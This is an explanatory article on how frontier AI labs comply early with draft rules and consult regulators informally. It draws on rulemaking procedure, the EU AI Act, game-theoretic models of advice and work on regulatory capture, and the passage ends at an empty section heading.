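# Anticipatory compliance and informal consultation between AI labs and regulators

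## What are anticipatory compliance and informal consultation?

Anticipatory compliance means meeting the expected requirements of a rule before the rule is final, in force, or enforced. For example, a bank might start keeping a new kind of record because a published draft rule will probably require it. In a formal consultation, a regulator publishes a draft and invites written comments from anyone by a deadline. Informal consultation is contact between officials and selected firms outside that procedure, such as a meeting, a call, a workshop, or a private look at a text.

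These practices are old in finance and telecommunications. They matter for AI because governments are writing their first rules for frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability of their time), while a few companies hold most of the knowledge about how those models behave. The EU's new duties for developers applied from August 2025, but the fines did not apply until August 2026. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, kept it from the public. Researchers disagree about whether such arrangements improve the oversight of frontier AI or mainly let firms shape the rules.

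### One rule from first idea to enforcement

Suppose a US agency wants to require every developer of a frontier model to report any theft of the model's weights within three days. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that make the model work. The agency would follow the usual steps for making a federal regulation, which the Office of the Federal Register describes in *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013).

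The process starts with an entry on the agenda of planned regulations that US agencies publish each spring and fall. An accident, a petition, a lawsuit or an order from Congress may put an item there. A lab learns little from the entry beyond the subject, and there is little to build yet, except perhaps a log of security incidents that the lab would want anyway. But nearly everything is still open, including whether there will be a rule at all.

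The agency's staff then start asking outsiders for information. The lab's head of security might explain to them that an investigator needs a week to tell a real theft from a false alarm. Lawyers call this an ex parte contact, meaning a private communication with a rulemaking official without the other interested parties present. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended in 2014 that agencies put no restrictions on such talks before a draft appears, because at that stage they help staff gather facts and are less likely to do harm. The lab learns what worries the officials and can sketch a reporting process. It can also still influence the basic terms of the rule, such as whether the three days run from the first suspicion or from confirmation.

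The agency then publishes the draft with its reasons, its legal authority and usually the full text. Every company can now see the exact wording, including those that never met with the agency. The lab can design its report form around the draft, choose someone to file the report and work out the cost. A sensible lab starts with the requirements it expects to remain in the final version.

Publishing the draft opens the notice-and-comment period, the main American form of formal consultation, in which anyone may respond in writing. The period usually lasts 30 to 60 days. The law sets no length, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), though a presidential order recommends at least 60 days. The agency may not decide by counting comments for and against. It has to reason from the record and answer the major criticisms, so one lab's data on false alarms can matter more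 than a thousand form letters. The changes a lab can win are narrower than before the draft, because the agency can immediately adopt a minor change, or one that grows logically out of the draft, while a major change may require a second draft. The lab could get five days to report instead of three, but probably couldn't replace the reports with an annual audit. Private meetings can continue, but ACUS recommends that at this stage agencies disclose who met whom, when and where, and file a summary of what they discussed.

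The European Commission, the EU's executive, ran a consultation of this kind from 12 March to 9 April 2026 on draft procedures for enforcing its AI law. The law firm CMS explained in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) that the Commission might demand access to source code and model weights, and that a company facing preliminary findings might get as little as 14 days and at most 50 pages to respond. A company could use this information to start organising files and choosing lawyers.

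In the imaginary case, the agency publishes its final rule. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 for major rules, and the lab spends that time finishing the compliance work it began months earlier. If the lab still wants the text changed, it has to ask a court to strike the rule down, persuade Congress to overturn it, or petition the agency to start a new rulemaking.

The final text of a rule leaves some questions open, such as whether an employee copying an old model onto a laptop counts as theft. The agency will answer in informal guidance, a non-binding statement of how it reads or will enforce the rule, which it can issue without notice and comment. The lab regains some of the influence it lost when the text became final, since whoever asks the question gets to describe the case. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*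 are a real example. They explain, among other things, when a model counts as general-purpose and when someone who modifies a model takes on its developer's duties. The Commission says in a single sentence that the guidelines are not legally binding and that they "will guide enforcement".

Some rules also have a grace period, during which the duty applies but the penalties do not. The lab can file imperfect reports, learn which ones satisfy officials, and correct the rest. It can still affect how officials interpret the rule, though it can no longer change the text.

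The Commission's AI Office then moved to enforcement. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, it sent its first formal requests for information to model developers. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that he had found the Office "very cooperative" until then. The Office now expected companies to have checked whether the law covered them, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. A company that had waited for the deadline would have had to do all this while answering the Office's questions.

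Some regulators also practise continuous supervision, staying in regular contact with a firm and examining its conduct without waiting for a breach. The AI Office does a version of this in what it calls technical compliance dialogues, where it discusses with developers how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission, in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls these a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough.

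With each step, the lab learns more about the rule but usually has less power to change it. Private soundings are so valuable to a lab because they tell it a good deal about the rule while the text can still be changed.

### Channels that need no new rule

A firm that is unsure whether a plan is legal can ask the regulator first. In a no-action letter, the regulator's staff tell the firm that, on the facts it has described, they will not recommend enforcement. According to *No Action Letters*, an explainer from the US securities regulator, the SEC, other firms in substantially similar circumstances may sometimes rely on a letter too, and staff can change their position later. In December 2025 the SEC (2025) sent one to the Depository Trust Company, a clearing agency that holds securities for banks and brokers, about a pilot scheme for recording holdings on a blockchain. The company had proposed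 limiting the pilot to large US stocks, Treasury securities and major index funds, and giving the staff quarterly reports and notice of system failures. The staff took no position on the law, set the letter to lapse three years after launch and kept the right to revoke it at any time. The request and the reply are both dated 11 December, so the two sides almost certainly worked out the terms beforehand.

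A code of practice is a detailed voluntary text that a firm can follow to show that it meets a broader legal duty. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to do so. Most of these developers have signed it, and the Commission expects those that have not to report how else they plan to comply. A separate code covers the Act's transparency duties, such as labelling AI-generated images. It had more than 180 signatories by the end of July, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

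A voluntary commitment has even less legal force. It is a public promise by a firm to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Under President Biden, leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with a new division of the Commerce Department. In September 2026, President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a new pact. By early November, his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

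### Why firms follow texts that do not bind them

Firms may lawfully ignore guidance, but they often face overwhelming pressure to follow it, according to Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). Parrillo, a law professor, interviewed 135 people, including officials, industry lawyers, executives and campaigners, across eight fields of US regulation. He concluded that the pressure comes mostly from how Congress designed each regulatory scheme and seldom from officials acting in bad faith. He also cites estimates that guidance runs to twenty, forty or even two hundred times as many pages as the regulations themselves.

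Parrillo traces the pressure to several sources. Some firms need an agency's approval before they can act, and when the decision is slow and uncertain, it makes sense to do whatever the agency seems to want. Others are constantly monitored by an agency that applies a complicated body of law. They will break some provision sooner or later, so they build trust in advance, partly by following guidance. Firms also employ more and more compliance officers, whose training and careers give them reasons to stay on good terms with the regulator.

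The last source is the risk of punishment, which depends on the chance that the agency notices, the cost of the proceeding, win or lose, the chance of losing and the size of the sanction. In a hypothetical case, a lab expects a 10% chance of detection, $5 million in legal costs, a 30% chance of losing and a $100 million fine. Ignoring the guidance would then cost it an average of 0.1 × ($5 million + 0.3 × $100 million), or $3.5 million. If following the guidance costs less than that, the lab will follow it, even though it would have a 70% chance of winning in court.

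An agency can excuse a firm from its guidance, but the firm's competitors will then protest or ask for the same exception. Officials who foresee this tend to refuse everyone, so the guidance becomes binding in practice without anyone intending it to.

Parrillo's evidence comes from people describing their own and others' motives, so it is better for explaining the pressure than for measuring it. He also found the pressure weak in some areas, including workplace safety rules outside large firms. Applied to AI, his account would predict that developers take the Commission's guidelines seriously, because they have regular contact with the Commission and face large fines. It would also predict that they treat a promise to the White House more lightly, unless they fear losing something else the government controls.

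### Complying, advising and negotiating

People tend to use "working with the regulator" to describe early compliance, advice and negotiation, which differ in important ways. A lab complies early when it changes its conduct to fit rules it expects, without changing the rules themselves. It advises when it gives officials facts or arguments that they are free to ignore. It negotiates when the result depends on its consent and each side gives something up.

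One way to tell advice from negotiation is to ask what would happen if the lab walked out. Officials who were only getting advice would lose some information and carry on, whereas a negotiated deal would fall through or get worse. US law allows open negotiation through negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency invites members of the interested groups to seek a consensus and may then base its published draft rule on their agreement. Voluntary commitments involve negotiation almost by definition, because a firm can decline to sign. The Depository Trust Company's letter was closer to a bargain than to the legal opinion it resembles, because the company accepted limits and reporting in exchange for forbearance.

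Early compliance can also turn into influence. A lab that has built its systems around a seven-day reporting deadline has a financial interest in keeping it and will say so in its comments, and an agency that finds the deadline already working across the industry can easily adopt it. But a lab may also build to a draft it dislikes and opposed, just to be safe. Early compliance is therefore very weak evidence of who shaped the rule. Better evidence comes from how the text changed and who asked for the changes.

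### Who regulates frontier AI

The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information and access to models, require safety measures, and fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover. It enforces the AI Act alongside national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor.

The US has no single AI regulator. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. A federal power to block unsafe models was still a Senate draft in September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department, assesses new models for the federal government. The administration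 recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to the White House.

In China the lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet authority. In 2023 it issued the main rules for public generative AI services jointly with six other bodies, including the ministries for industry, science and public security. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer these services to the public, if the services could sway opinion.

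### Two answers to the main question

Defenders of early compliance and private consultation argue that a firm knows more than its regulator about its technology, costs and risks. The gap is wide in AI. Days before its powers began, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and CAISSI's $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Officials with so few resources can hardly write workable rules without talking to the labs, and labs will share some facts only in confidence. ACUS makes this point about any field that involves sensitive information, and adds that people speak more candidly face to face. A rule can also take years to finish, and a lab that builds to the draft has its safeguards running in the meantime. It also finds out which requirements don't work while there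 is still time to fix them.

Critics think these practices can lead to regulatory capture, in which industry steers regulation, by corrupt or honest means, towards its own interests and away from the public's. Officials who hear mainly from a few companies may come to see the problem as those companies do. ACUS lists dangers as well as benefits: some people get more access than others, and when officials rely on information outside the public file, opponents cannot answer it and judges cannot weigh it. Early compliance may be symbolic, consisting of policies, offices and documents that change conduct little, and officials may then adopt it as the standard because it already exists. These critics see the small staff in Brussels as a reason to worry about consultation, because a unit that needs the labs' information may also be unable to check it. They can also point to CAISSI, which has stopped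 publishing its research.

Much of the disagreement is about two factual questions: how well regulators can check what labs tell them, and how often early compliance changes a lab's practices as well as its filings.

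## Why do firms comply early, and why do regulators talk to them first?

A lab that builds to a draft rule spends money on a requirement that may change or never take effect. It accepts this risk because building later usually costs more. The invented figures below show when the risk is worth taking.

Suppose a lab can build a system for reporting security incidents today for $10 million. If it waits for the final rule, the same system will cost $16 million, because the lab will have to hire in a hurry and change software its staff already use every day. If it builds now and the final rule differs from the draft, rework will cost another $8 million. The lab thinks that, if a rule is issued, there is a 50% chance it will differ from the draft.

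Waiting costs $16 million if the rule is adopted and nothing if it isn't. Building now costs $10 million either way, plus an average of $4 million for rework if the rule is adopted. If *p* is the chance of adoption, building now is cheaper when 10 + 4*p* is less than 16*p*, which happens when *p* is above about 83%. A lab that can only read the draft therefore has to be quite sure the rule will be adopted before it starts building.

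Now suppose the lab has talked to the officials writing the text, learned which parts they mean to keep, and persuaded them to drop a clause it couldn't meet. The chance of a mismatch falls to 20% and the average rework cost to $1.6 million, so building now is cheaper on average than waiting if adoption is more than about 69% likely. Two labs that both put the odds of adoption at 75% can therefore sensibly make different choices. Waiting would cost either lab an average of $12 million, while building would cost $11.2 million with contacts and $13 million without them, so only the lab with contacts builds.

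The effect also runs the other way. A lab that waits will build once, to whatever the final text requires, so keeping that text close to the draft saves it nothing. A lab that has already built saves $2.4 million on average if the rule arrives. Contact with officials makes early building more attractive, and early building makes contact with officials more valuable. (The sums come out the same whether the lab changed the text or only found out what it would say. For everyone else the difference is large, because only in the first case does the public get a different rule.)

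Building early also gives a lab much less reason to fight the rule, which would then cost it only the rework instead of $16 million. If its rivals haven't built yet, it may even hope that the rule goes through. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A $10 million system is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 20% for a start-up that takes in $50 million.

Once large firms had complied with American limits on cotton dust in workplaces, they stopped asking for changes. The economist W. Kip Viscusi presumed they liked that the capital costs kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use the case to warn against quick conclusions. Rules also last because of inertia, because American institutions make any change difficult, or because the public supports them.

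### Certainty, leniency and heading off a stricter law

A firm under a broad duty, such as the duty to reduce systemic risks, can't know whether its measures are good enough until somebody challenges them. Following a text that the regulator has approved removes most of that doubt by giving the firm a list of things to do. *Encouraging regulatory conversations*, by the legal scholar Julia Black and a colleague, observes that regulators want to judge firms by outcomes, but that both regulators and firms prefer "the comfortable certainties of checklists".

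Leniency is worth money in the same way. Suppose a record of early effort cuts the fines that the lab expects after adoption by $2 million. The lab with no influence over the text now finds it worth building at 71% instead of 83%. Parrillo's interviewees described an unspoken version of this trade, in which firms earn trust before they need it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes writing the trade into statute. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify labs that chose to meet a higher standard of care, and those labs would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

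Firms may also comply early to prevent a rule from being passed. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, analysed this as a problem of deterrence. Supporters of a law must spend time and money to get it passed. With invented figures again, say that a strict law would be worth 30 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 12. If firms do nothing, the campaign goes ahead for a net gain of 18. If firms adopt safeguards worth 19, the law would add only 11, which is less than the campaign would cost, so its supporters don't campaign. The firms deter their opponents by making them better off, with 19 instead of 18, whereas a company usually deters a competitor by making its prospects worse.

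Maxwell and his co-authors also studied data on toxic chemical releases. They treated growing membership in conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that firms cut their releases as the threat grew.

In the example, the public is slightly better off with the voluntary safeguards (19) than after a successful campaign (18). That will always be so if campaigners judge the safeguards correctly, since otherwise they would have campaigned. But if the safeguards look worth 19 and are really worth 8, the campaign still stops, and the public ends up 10 worse off than after a successful campaign. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* suggests that this is a realistic worry. In its experiments, relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter government rules, and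 the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The experiments concerned environmental policy, so they can't settle how people react to promises about AI. If anything, campaigners should find a lab's safeguards harder to judge, because model safety has no unit of measurement comparable to pounds of chemical releases.

### What officials get from talking

Officials talk to firms mostly to narrow the gap in knowledge between them. Ball lists tasks that only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility for, including checking training data for security vulnerabilities, making models resistant to attacks and monitoring use for illicit requests.

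In the imaginary case of the three-day deadline for reporting stolen model weights, a short talk with a security engineer could spare the agency many false alarms. Reiss (2012), a legal scholar, argues that industry can help regulators avoid harmful side effects, and that evidence should settle whether a close relationship serves the public in a given field. Contact also gives regulators early warning. New capabilities appear first in a few companies' models, and Ball argues that watching those companies shows the state what many others will soon be able to do.

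In *Regulatory conversations* (2002), Black described regulation as largely a matter of communication. Besides exchanging facts, officials and firms develop a shared language, which lets them coordinate. But that language also shapes how they think, and it reflects the values of the side whose terms are adopted. An official who has learned to discuss a risk in the labs' vocabulary will find some remedies easier to think of than others.

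Talking to firms also helps regulators enforce rules, provided the regulators can impose penalties if talking fails. The standard account, *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), borrows an example from the political scientist John Scholz. An agency wants to remove sulphur from a factory's smoke. It can be flexible and overlook technical violations, or it can insist on the letter of the rule. The firm can cooperate with the purpose of the rule or evade it.

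| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2m | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4m |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1m | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3m |

If the two sides meet only once, each does better by being uncooperative, whatever the other does. The firm saves $1 million by evading, and the agency prevents 25 more tons of pollution by being strict. So neither cooperates (the bottom right corner), and the air is dirtier and the firm poorer than if both had cooperated.

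Firms have more reason to cooperate when they deal with an agency repeatedly. Suppose the agency plays tit for tat: it starts out flexible, turns strict as soon as the firm evades, and becomes flexible again once the firm cooperates. A firm that evades once saves $1 million. In the next round it has to cooperate under a strict agency to win back its trust, which costs $4 million instead of $2 million. Evasion therefore loses money if the firm gives the next round more than half the weight of the present one. This gives a firm good reason to cooperate if it expects to deal with the same officials for years, but not if it expects them to leave after an election.

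Ayres and Braithwaite add that fear of penalties is only part of why firms comply. Braithwaite interviewed executives in industries including pharmaceuticals and coal mining, and found that many wanted to obey the law because it was the law, even some who admitted that their industry often broke it. An agency that relies only on persuasion gets exploited by firms that obey only when it is in their interest, while one that relies mainly on punishment destroys the goodwill of the others and teaches them to resist. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore propose a pyramid of measures, in which the regulator starts with persuasion and moves up only when that fails, first to deterrent penalties and finally to revoking the firm's licence. They expect that the more severe the final sanction is, the less often the regulator will have to escalate.

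The European AI Office's dialogues with developers fit this scheme and are backed by heavy fines. A voluntary commitment to the White House also relies on cooperation but has very little enforcement behind it.

### How much can an interested adviser tell a regulator?

Officials know that a lab wants looser rules than they do. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser with this kind of bias.

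Suppose that how loose a rule can safely be is measured on a scale from 0, the strictest possible, to 1, the loosest. The lab knows the right value. The regulator knows only that every value is equally likely, and wants the rule to match the right one. The lab wants the rule to be looser than that by a fixed amount, *b*, and the regulator knows this. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the rule it wants and the rule it gets. What the lab tells the regulator doesn't itself affect either side's loss, and the regulator can't check it. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk.

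The lab can't credibly report the exact number. Say the lab wants a rule 0.05 higher than the regulator does (*b* = 0.05) and the true value is 0.40. If the regulator believed whatever it heard, the lab would report 0.45 and get exactly the rule it wanted. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.05, the lab would add more, and exact numbers would stop carrying information. Crawford and Sobel proved that the lab can be believed only when it reports which of a few ranges the truth lies in. The regulator then sets the rule at the middle of that range.

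The borders between the ranges must be set so that no lab gains by lying about which range it is in. A lab whose true value falls exactly on a border must be equally happy with the rules it would get from claiming the lower and upper ranges. If the lower range has width *w* and the upper has width *v*, those rules lie *w*/2 below the border and *v*/2 above it. The lab's favourite rule is *b* above the border, which is halfway between the two rules when *w*/2 + *b* = *v*/2 − *b*. So *v* = *w* + 4*b*, and each range must be 4*b* wider than the one below it.

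At *b* = 0.05, each range is 0.2 wider than the last. Three ranges fit on the scale, with widths of about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, which puts the cut points at about 0.133 and 0.467. Four ranges would need at least 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. At *b* = 0.25, the second range alone would take up the entire scale, so there can be only one range, and the regulator learns nothing from what the lab says.

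| Lab's bias *b* | Possible messages | Cut points | Cut in the regulator's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

The last column compares the regulator with one who hears nothing and sets the rule at 0.5. An adviser with an obvious but small interest is still very useful, but quickly becomes less so as the interest grows.

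The ranges get wider towards the loose end, so a claim that a loose rule is safe is always the vaguest thing the lab can say. A lab that calls for a strict rule is speaking against its own interest, so the regulator can take it almost literally. At *b* = 0.05, the regulator can infer from that message that the truth is between 0 and 0.133. Labs with many different true values would like to claim that a loose rule is safe, so the claim stays honest only if it leads to a rule so loose that a lab with a low value doesn't want it. The regulator learns from this claim only that the truth is between 0.467 and 1, and sets the rule at 0.733. That is far too loose if the truth is 0.5, and too strict if the truth is 0.95, when the lab has an excellent case for a looser rule but no way to convey it.

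This changes when the regulator can check the lab's evidence. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that began with Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which the informed side can withhold information but can't fake it. Suppose each lab has results from tests that the regulator could rerun. A lab that says nothing gets the average rule, 0.5, so every lab whose true value is above 0.5 shows its results. The regulator then knows that the silent labs lie between 0 and 0.5 and gives them 0.25. Labs above 0.25 now show theirs too, and this continues until only the labs with the worst results stay silent. The regulator learns every lab's value without requiring disclosure.

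This works only if officials know that the lab has results and are able to rerun them. If the lab might never have run the test, officials can infer little from its silence. A team as small as the AI Office's evaluation unit may be limited in practice by how many results it can rerun. Kartik's analysis falls between the two cases. Labs can lie, but lying has some downside for them, so more information gets through than if lying had no downside.

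The same game gives a reason to let firms draft rules. If the regulator let the lab write the rule, the rule would always be looser than it should be by *b*, but it would use everything the lab knows. At *b* = 0.05, the average squared error would be 0.0025, compared with about 0.016 when the lab advises and the regulator decides. This may be the best theoretical argument for what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, in which firms write their own rules, the state ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the firms don't.

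But the lab's errors all make the rule too loose, and squared error counts them the same as equally large errors that make it too strict. If a loose rule can lead to a catastrophe and a strict one merely delays a product, the regulator should give more weight to loose errors, and may well prefer the less accurate arrangement. The result also depends on *b* being small. Above about 0.29, a regulator who ignores the lab and guesses does better than one who lets it write the rule. Nobody has measured *b* for frontier AI, and the disagreement about consultation is partly about how large it is.

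### When consultation turns into capture

In Crawford and Sobel's analysis, the regulator knows how far the lab's interests differ from the public's. Theories of regulatory capture mostly describe what happens when officials no longer see that difference or no longer care about it.

Unfortunately, the conditions that help regulators and firms cooperate also help firms capture regulators. Braithwaite and the political scientist Peter Grabosky studied 96 Australian agencies and found that they prosecuted less and cooperated more when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept meeting the same firms, and when many inspectors came from the industry. Both tit for tat and capture would produce this pattern. Frontier AI already meets the first two conditions. The usual precautions against capture, such as rotating staff and limiting their discretion, also make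 cooperation harder.

Researchers describe several ways regulatory capture can happen, and each should leave different evidence. The rule on stolen weights is a convenient case for examining that evidence.

In the classic account, from 1971, George Stigler called the state a "potential resource or threat to every industry", a passage quoted in Georgetown Law's *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive*. He thought that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Engstrom (2013) gives the usual reasoning, which is that a few firms with a lot at stake organise more easily than many people who each lose a little. For the weights rule, this theory predicts that the big labs would support the rule and ask for expensive additions, such as a security centre staffed around the clock. It would count against the theory if the rule applied only to the leaders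 and they opposed it. The EU's heaviest duties do fall only on the most advanced models, which fits the theory badly. But Ball points out that a fixed threshold that catches only the frontier today will catch much smaller companies a few years later, when the leaders will already have paid to comply.

In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, firms weaken regulation instead of seeking more of it. They think most of the plausible cases of capture in recent decades fit this description. If AI labs were doing this, they would want the word "theft" to cover only confirmed theft, and would be content for the agency to have no budget for inspections. The evidence would be a text that gets weaker between drafts, or a sound text that nobody enforces.

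Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how officials who are determined to resist firms can still lose control of a rule, even if nobody is trying to manipulate them. American agencies must consider everything submitted while they write a rule, and the law gives participants no reason to be brief. Well-funded firms send letters, memoranda, formal comments and petitions until the issues become so technical that public interest groups lack the resources to keep reading. In the weights case, the labs would file thousands of pages on intrusion detection, the university groups would drop out, and the final rule would depend on details that only the labs could still argue about. Wagner developed this argument from environmental rules on pollution and toxic substances. The argument applies to formal consultation as well as to private meetings,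 because opening the file to everybody doesn't help much if only the labs can read it.

Engstrom contrasts Stigler's account with "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which officials come to think like the industry. Black's point about shared language suggests how that could happen. So does *Beyond Endogeneity* (2014), which summarises the theory that firms respond to vague legal terms with formal structures that suit their own management and may be only symbolic compliance, and that legal authorities then accept those structures as what the law meant. In the weights case, there might be no sign of pressure, but officials would discuss how fast a lab should report a theft and never ask whether it should have to prevent one. This kind of capture is the hardest to prove because the evidence consists of options that nobody raised.

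Suppose the deadline moves from three days to five after the labs meet the drafters. Any of these theories could explain the change, but investigators might also just need five days. Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for anyone who alleges capture. First, the accuser must state what the public interest requires, in a form that can be refuted. Here, it might require that officials learn of a theft before the thief can use the weights, without getting too many false alarms. Second, the accuser must show that the rule moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Third, the accuser must give evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

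This test is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases of capture. But they think people now far more often see capture where there is none. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to try to abolish the new railroad commission, because it would satisfy the public while supervising almost nothing. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the commission was captive. As Carpenter and Moss note, it proves only that one man with a stake in the matter expected the commission to be captured.

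Requiring intent also excludes the unplanned kind of information capture that Wagner describes, even if it produced exactly the rule that the labs would have chosen. Informal consultation makes the test much harder to pass, since the accuser needs evidence of what the firms asked for, and unrecorded meetings leave none. Meeting summaries, which ACUS recommends that agencies keep after a draft appears, protect honest officials and firms as well as the public.

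In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, partly because agencies that lack expertise must turn to the industry for guidance. He concludes that lawmakers should seldom write special rules for new technologies and should rely on general law, such as tort, contract and fraud law. Carpenter and Moss distinguish between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no rule or in need of a completely new one, and weak capture, which makes a rule less useful but still worth having. A five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights would be weak capture at worst, and repealing it would free the labs from the requirement altogether. General law would also come late in this case, because courts usually award damages after someone has suffered harm, and stolen weights may sit on a server for months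 before anyone uses them.

### A third party in the room

Ayres and Braithwaite propose to keep the benefits of cooperation by adding a third party, an arrangement they call tripartism. A public interest group would get all the information the regulator has, a place in its negotiations with the firm, and the same right to take the firm to court. Most Australian states had adopted something close to this for workplace safety. Elected union representatives could accompany the inspector, ask questions at the closing meeting, read the report and pursue enforcement themselves if the inspector did nothing.

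The main argument for tripartism is that it makes winning over the regulator less worthwhile, because a firm must win over other groups too. If, to use invented figures, a firm would gain 8 by winning over the regulator at a cost of 3, it will try. If two groups also have the power to sue, and each costs 3 to win over, the total cost rises to 9, which is more than the firm would gain. Some activists also can't be bought at any price. The example given is the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, whom only a foolish company would try to bribe.

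Crawford and Sobel's analysis also gives regulators a reason to consult safety groups. A group that wants rules to be 0.05 stricter than they should be has the lab's cut points in reverse, at 0.533 and 0.867. If the regulator asked only that group, the group's assurances that a loose rule was safe would be precise, and its alarms would be vague. Each adviser is most informative when it speaks against its own interest, so a regulator can learn something from a safety group that it couldn't learn from a lab.

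Ayres and Braithwaite don't want the third party to eliminate all sympathy between officials and firms. In the sulphur example, a strict agency can take advantage of a cooperative firm by making it remove 125 tons at its own expense. An agency that cares somewhat about the firm's costs won't do this, so the firm can safely be open with it. They call this efficient capture and think it is good for everyone. A lab that voluntarily reports a near miss similarly needs to trust officials not to take advantage of its openness. Sympathy becomes harmful when officials stay flexible with a firm that is cheating.

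One objection is that firms can win over the third party too. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that no further guardian is needed if the third party's position is open to challenge. Any member of any group should be able to see the deals, so that rivals can expose and replace a leader whom firms have won over. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their proposal, argues that they are too optimistic about the subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and doubts that giving groups regulatory powers would serve the general welfare any better.

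Outside groups may also undermine cooperation, since some attract members and money by fighting and may sue a firm that is cooperating. Scholz found, across 34 American states, that workplace safety enforcement prevented fewer injuries where workers filed more complaints. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that poor enforcement may have caused the complaints, and that filing a complaint is a very limited form of participation. They think groups pursue symbolic victories mostly because they are denied the chance to win real ones.

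For frontier AI, the hardest part of tripartism is probably the public interest group's right to see everything the regulator sees. A lab may be willing to describe a security weakness to three officials, but not if a campaign group's members could all read the file. Greater openness guards better against capture but reduces what the lab will volunteer. Ayres and Braithwaite say that tripartism fails where the weaker party lacks power and information, and they want the state to pay for technical advisers. Wagner's account of public interest groups flooded with information shows why a place in the discussions is not enough. A safety group that needed a lab's permission to test its models would be in an even weaker position.

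Businesses can act as the third party, as campaign groups do. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that an association of car rental firms could defend the public interest in well-made cars, since its members buy so many of them. By the same reasoning, insurers or large corporate customers might be useful in AI oversight, because they lose money when a model fails and can afford engineers. They would be less useful for preventing harms that fall on other people.

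Ayres and Braithwaite designed the simple version, in which one group takes part, for applying existing rules. They say it would be too narrow for writing rules. Braithwaite later turned to countries whose governments are too weak to escalate against powerful corporations alone. *Responsive regulation*, his summary, describes a pyramid in which their regulators escalate through a network of other actors.

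## How much do comments and private meetings change rules?

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to show that a rule moved towards the industry and that the industry helped to move it. Showing this for a single rule can take a long investigation. Some researchers have instead compared many rules to find patterns that one case can't reveal. Most of this work covers American federal agencies, whose draft rules, comments and reasons for decisions are on the public record.

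### Comments on a published draft

The simplest way to measure the influence of comments is to work out what commenters wanted and check whether the final rule moved their way. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that business had more influence when it sent a larger share of the comments.

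The main weakness is that they studied rules that attracted little public attention, with about 42 comments each, and a rule on frontier models would attract far more. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee 2006), a related study of 40 rules, found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. Influence doesn't depend only on numbers, either. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* reports the political scientist Maraam Dwidar's finding that agencies respond most to coalitions of different kinds of organisation.

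Agencies also discuss many comments without acting on them. Love (2026), as summarised in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When an agency cited a comment, the binding text stayed the same roughly two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love explains this as an effort to protect the rule in court. A long official reply to a lab's comment is therefore poor evidence that the comment changed the rule.

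### Contacts before the draft

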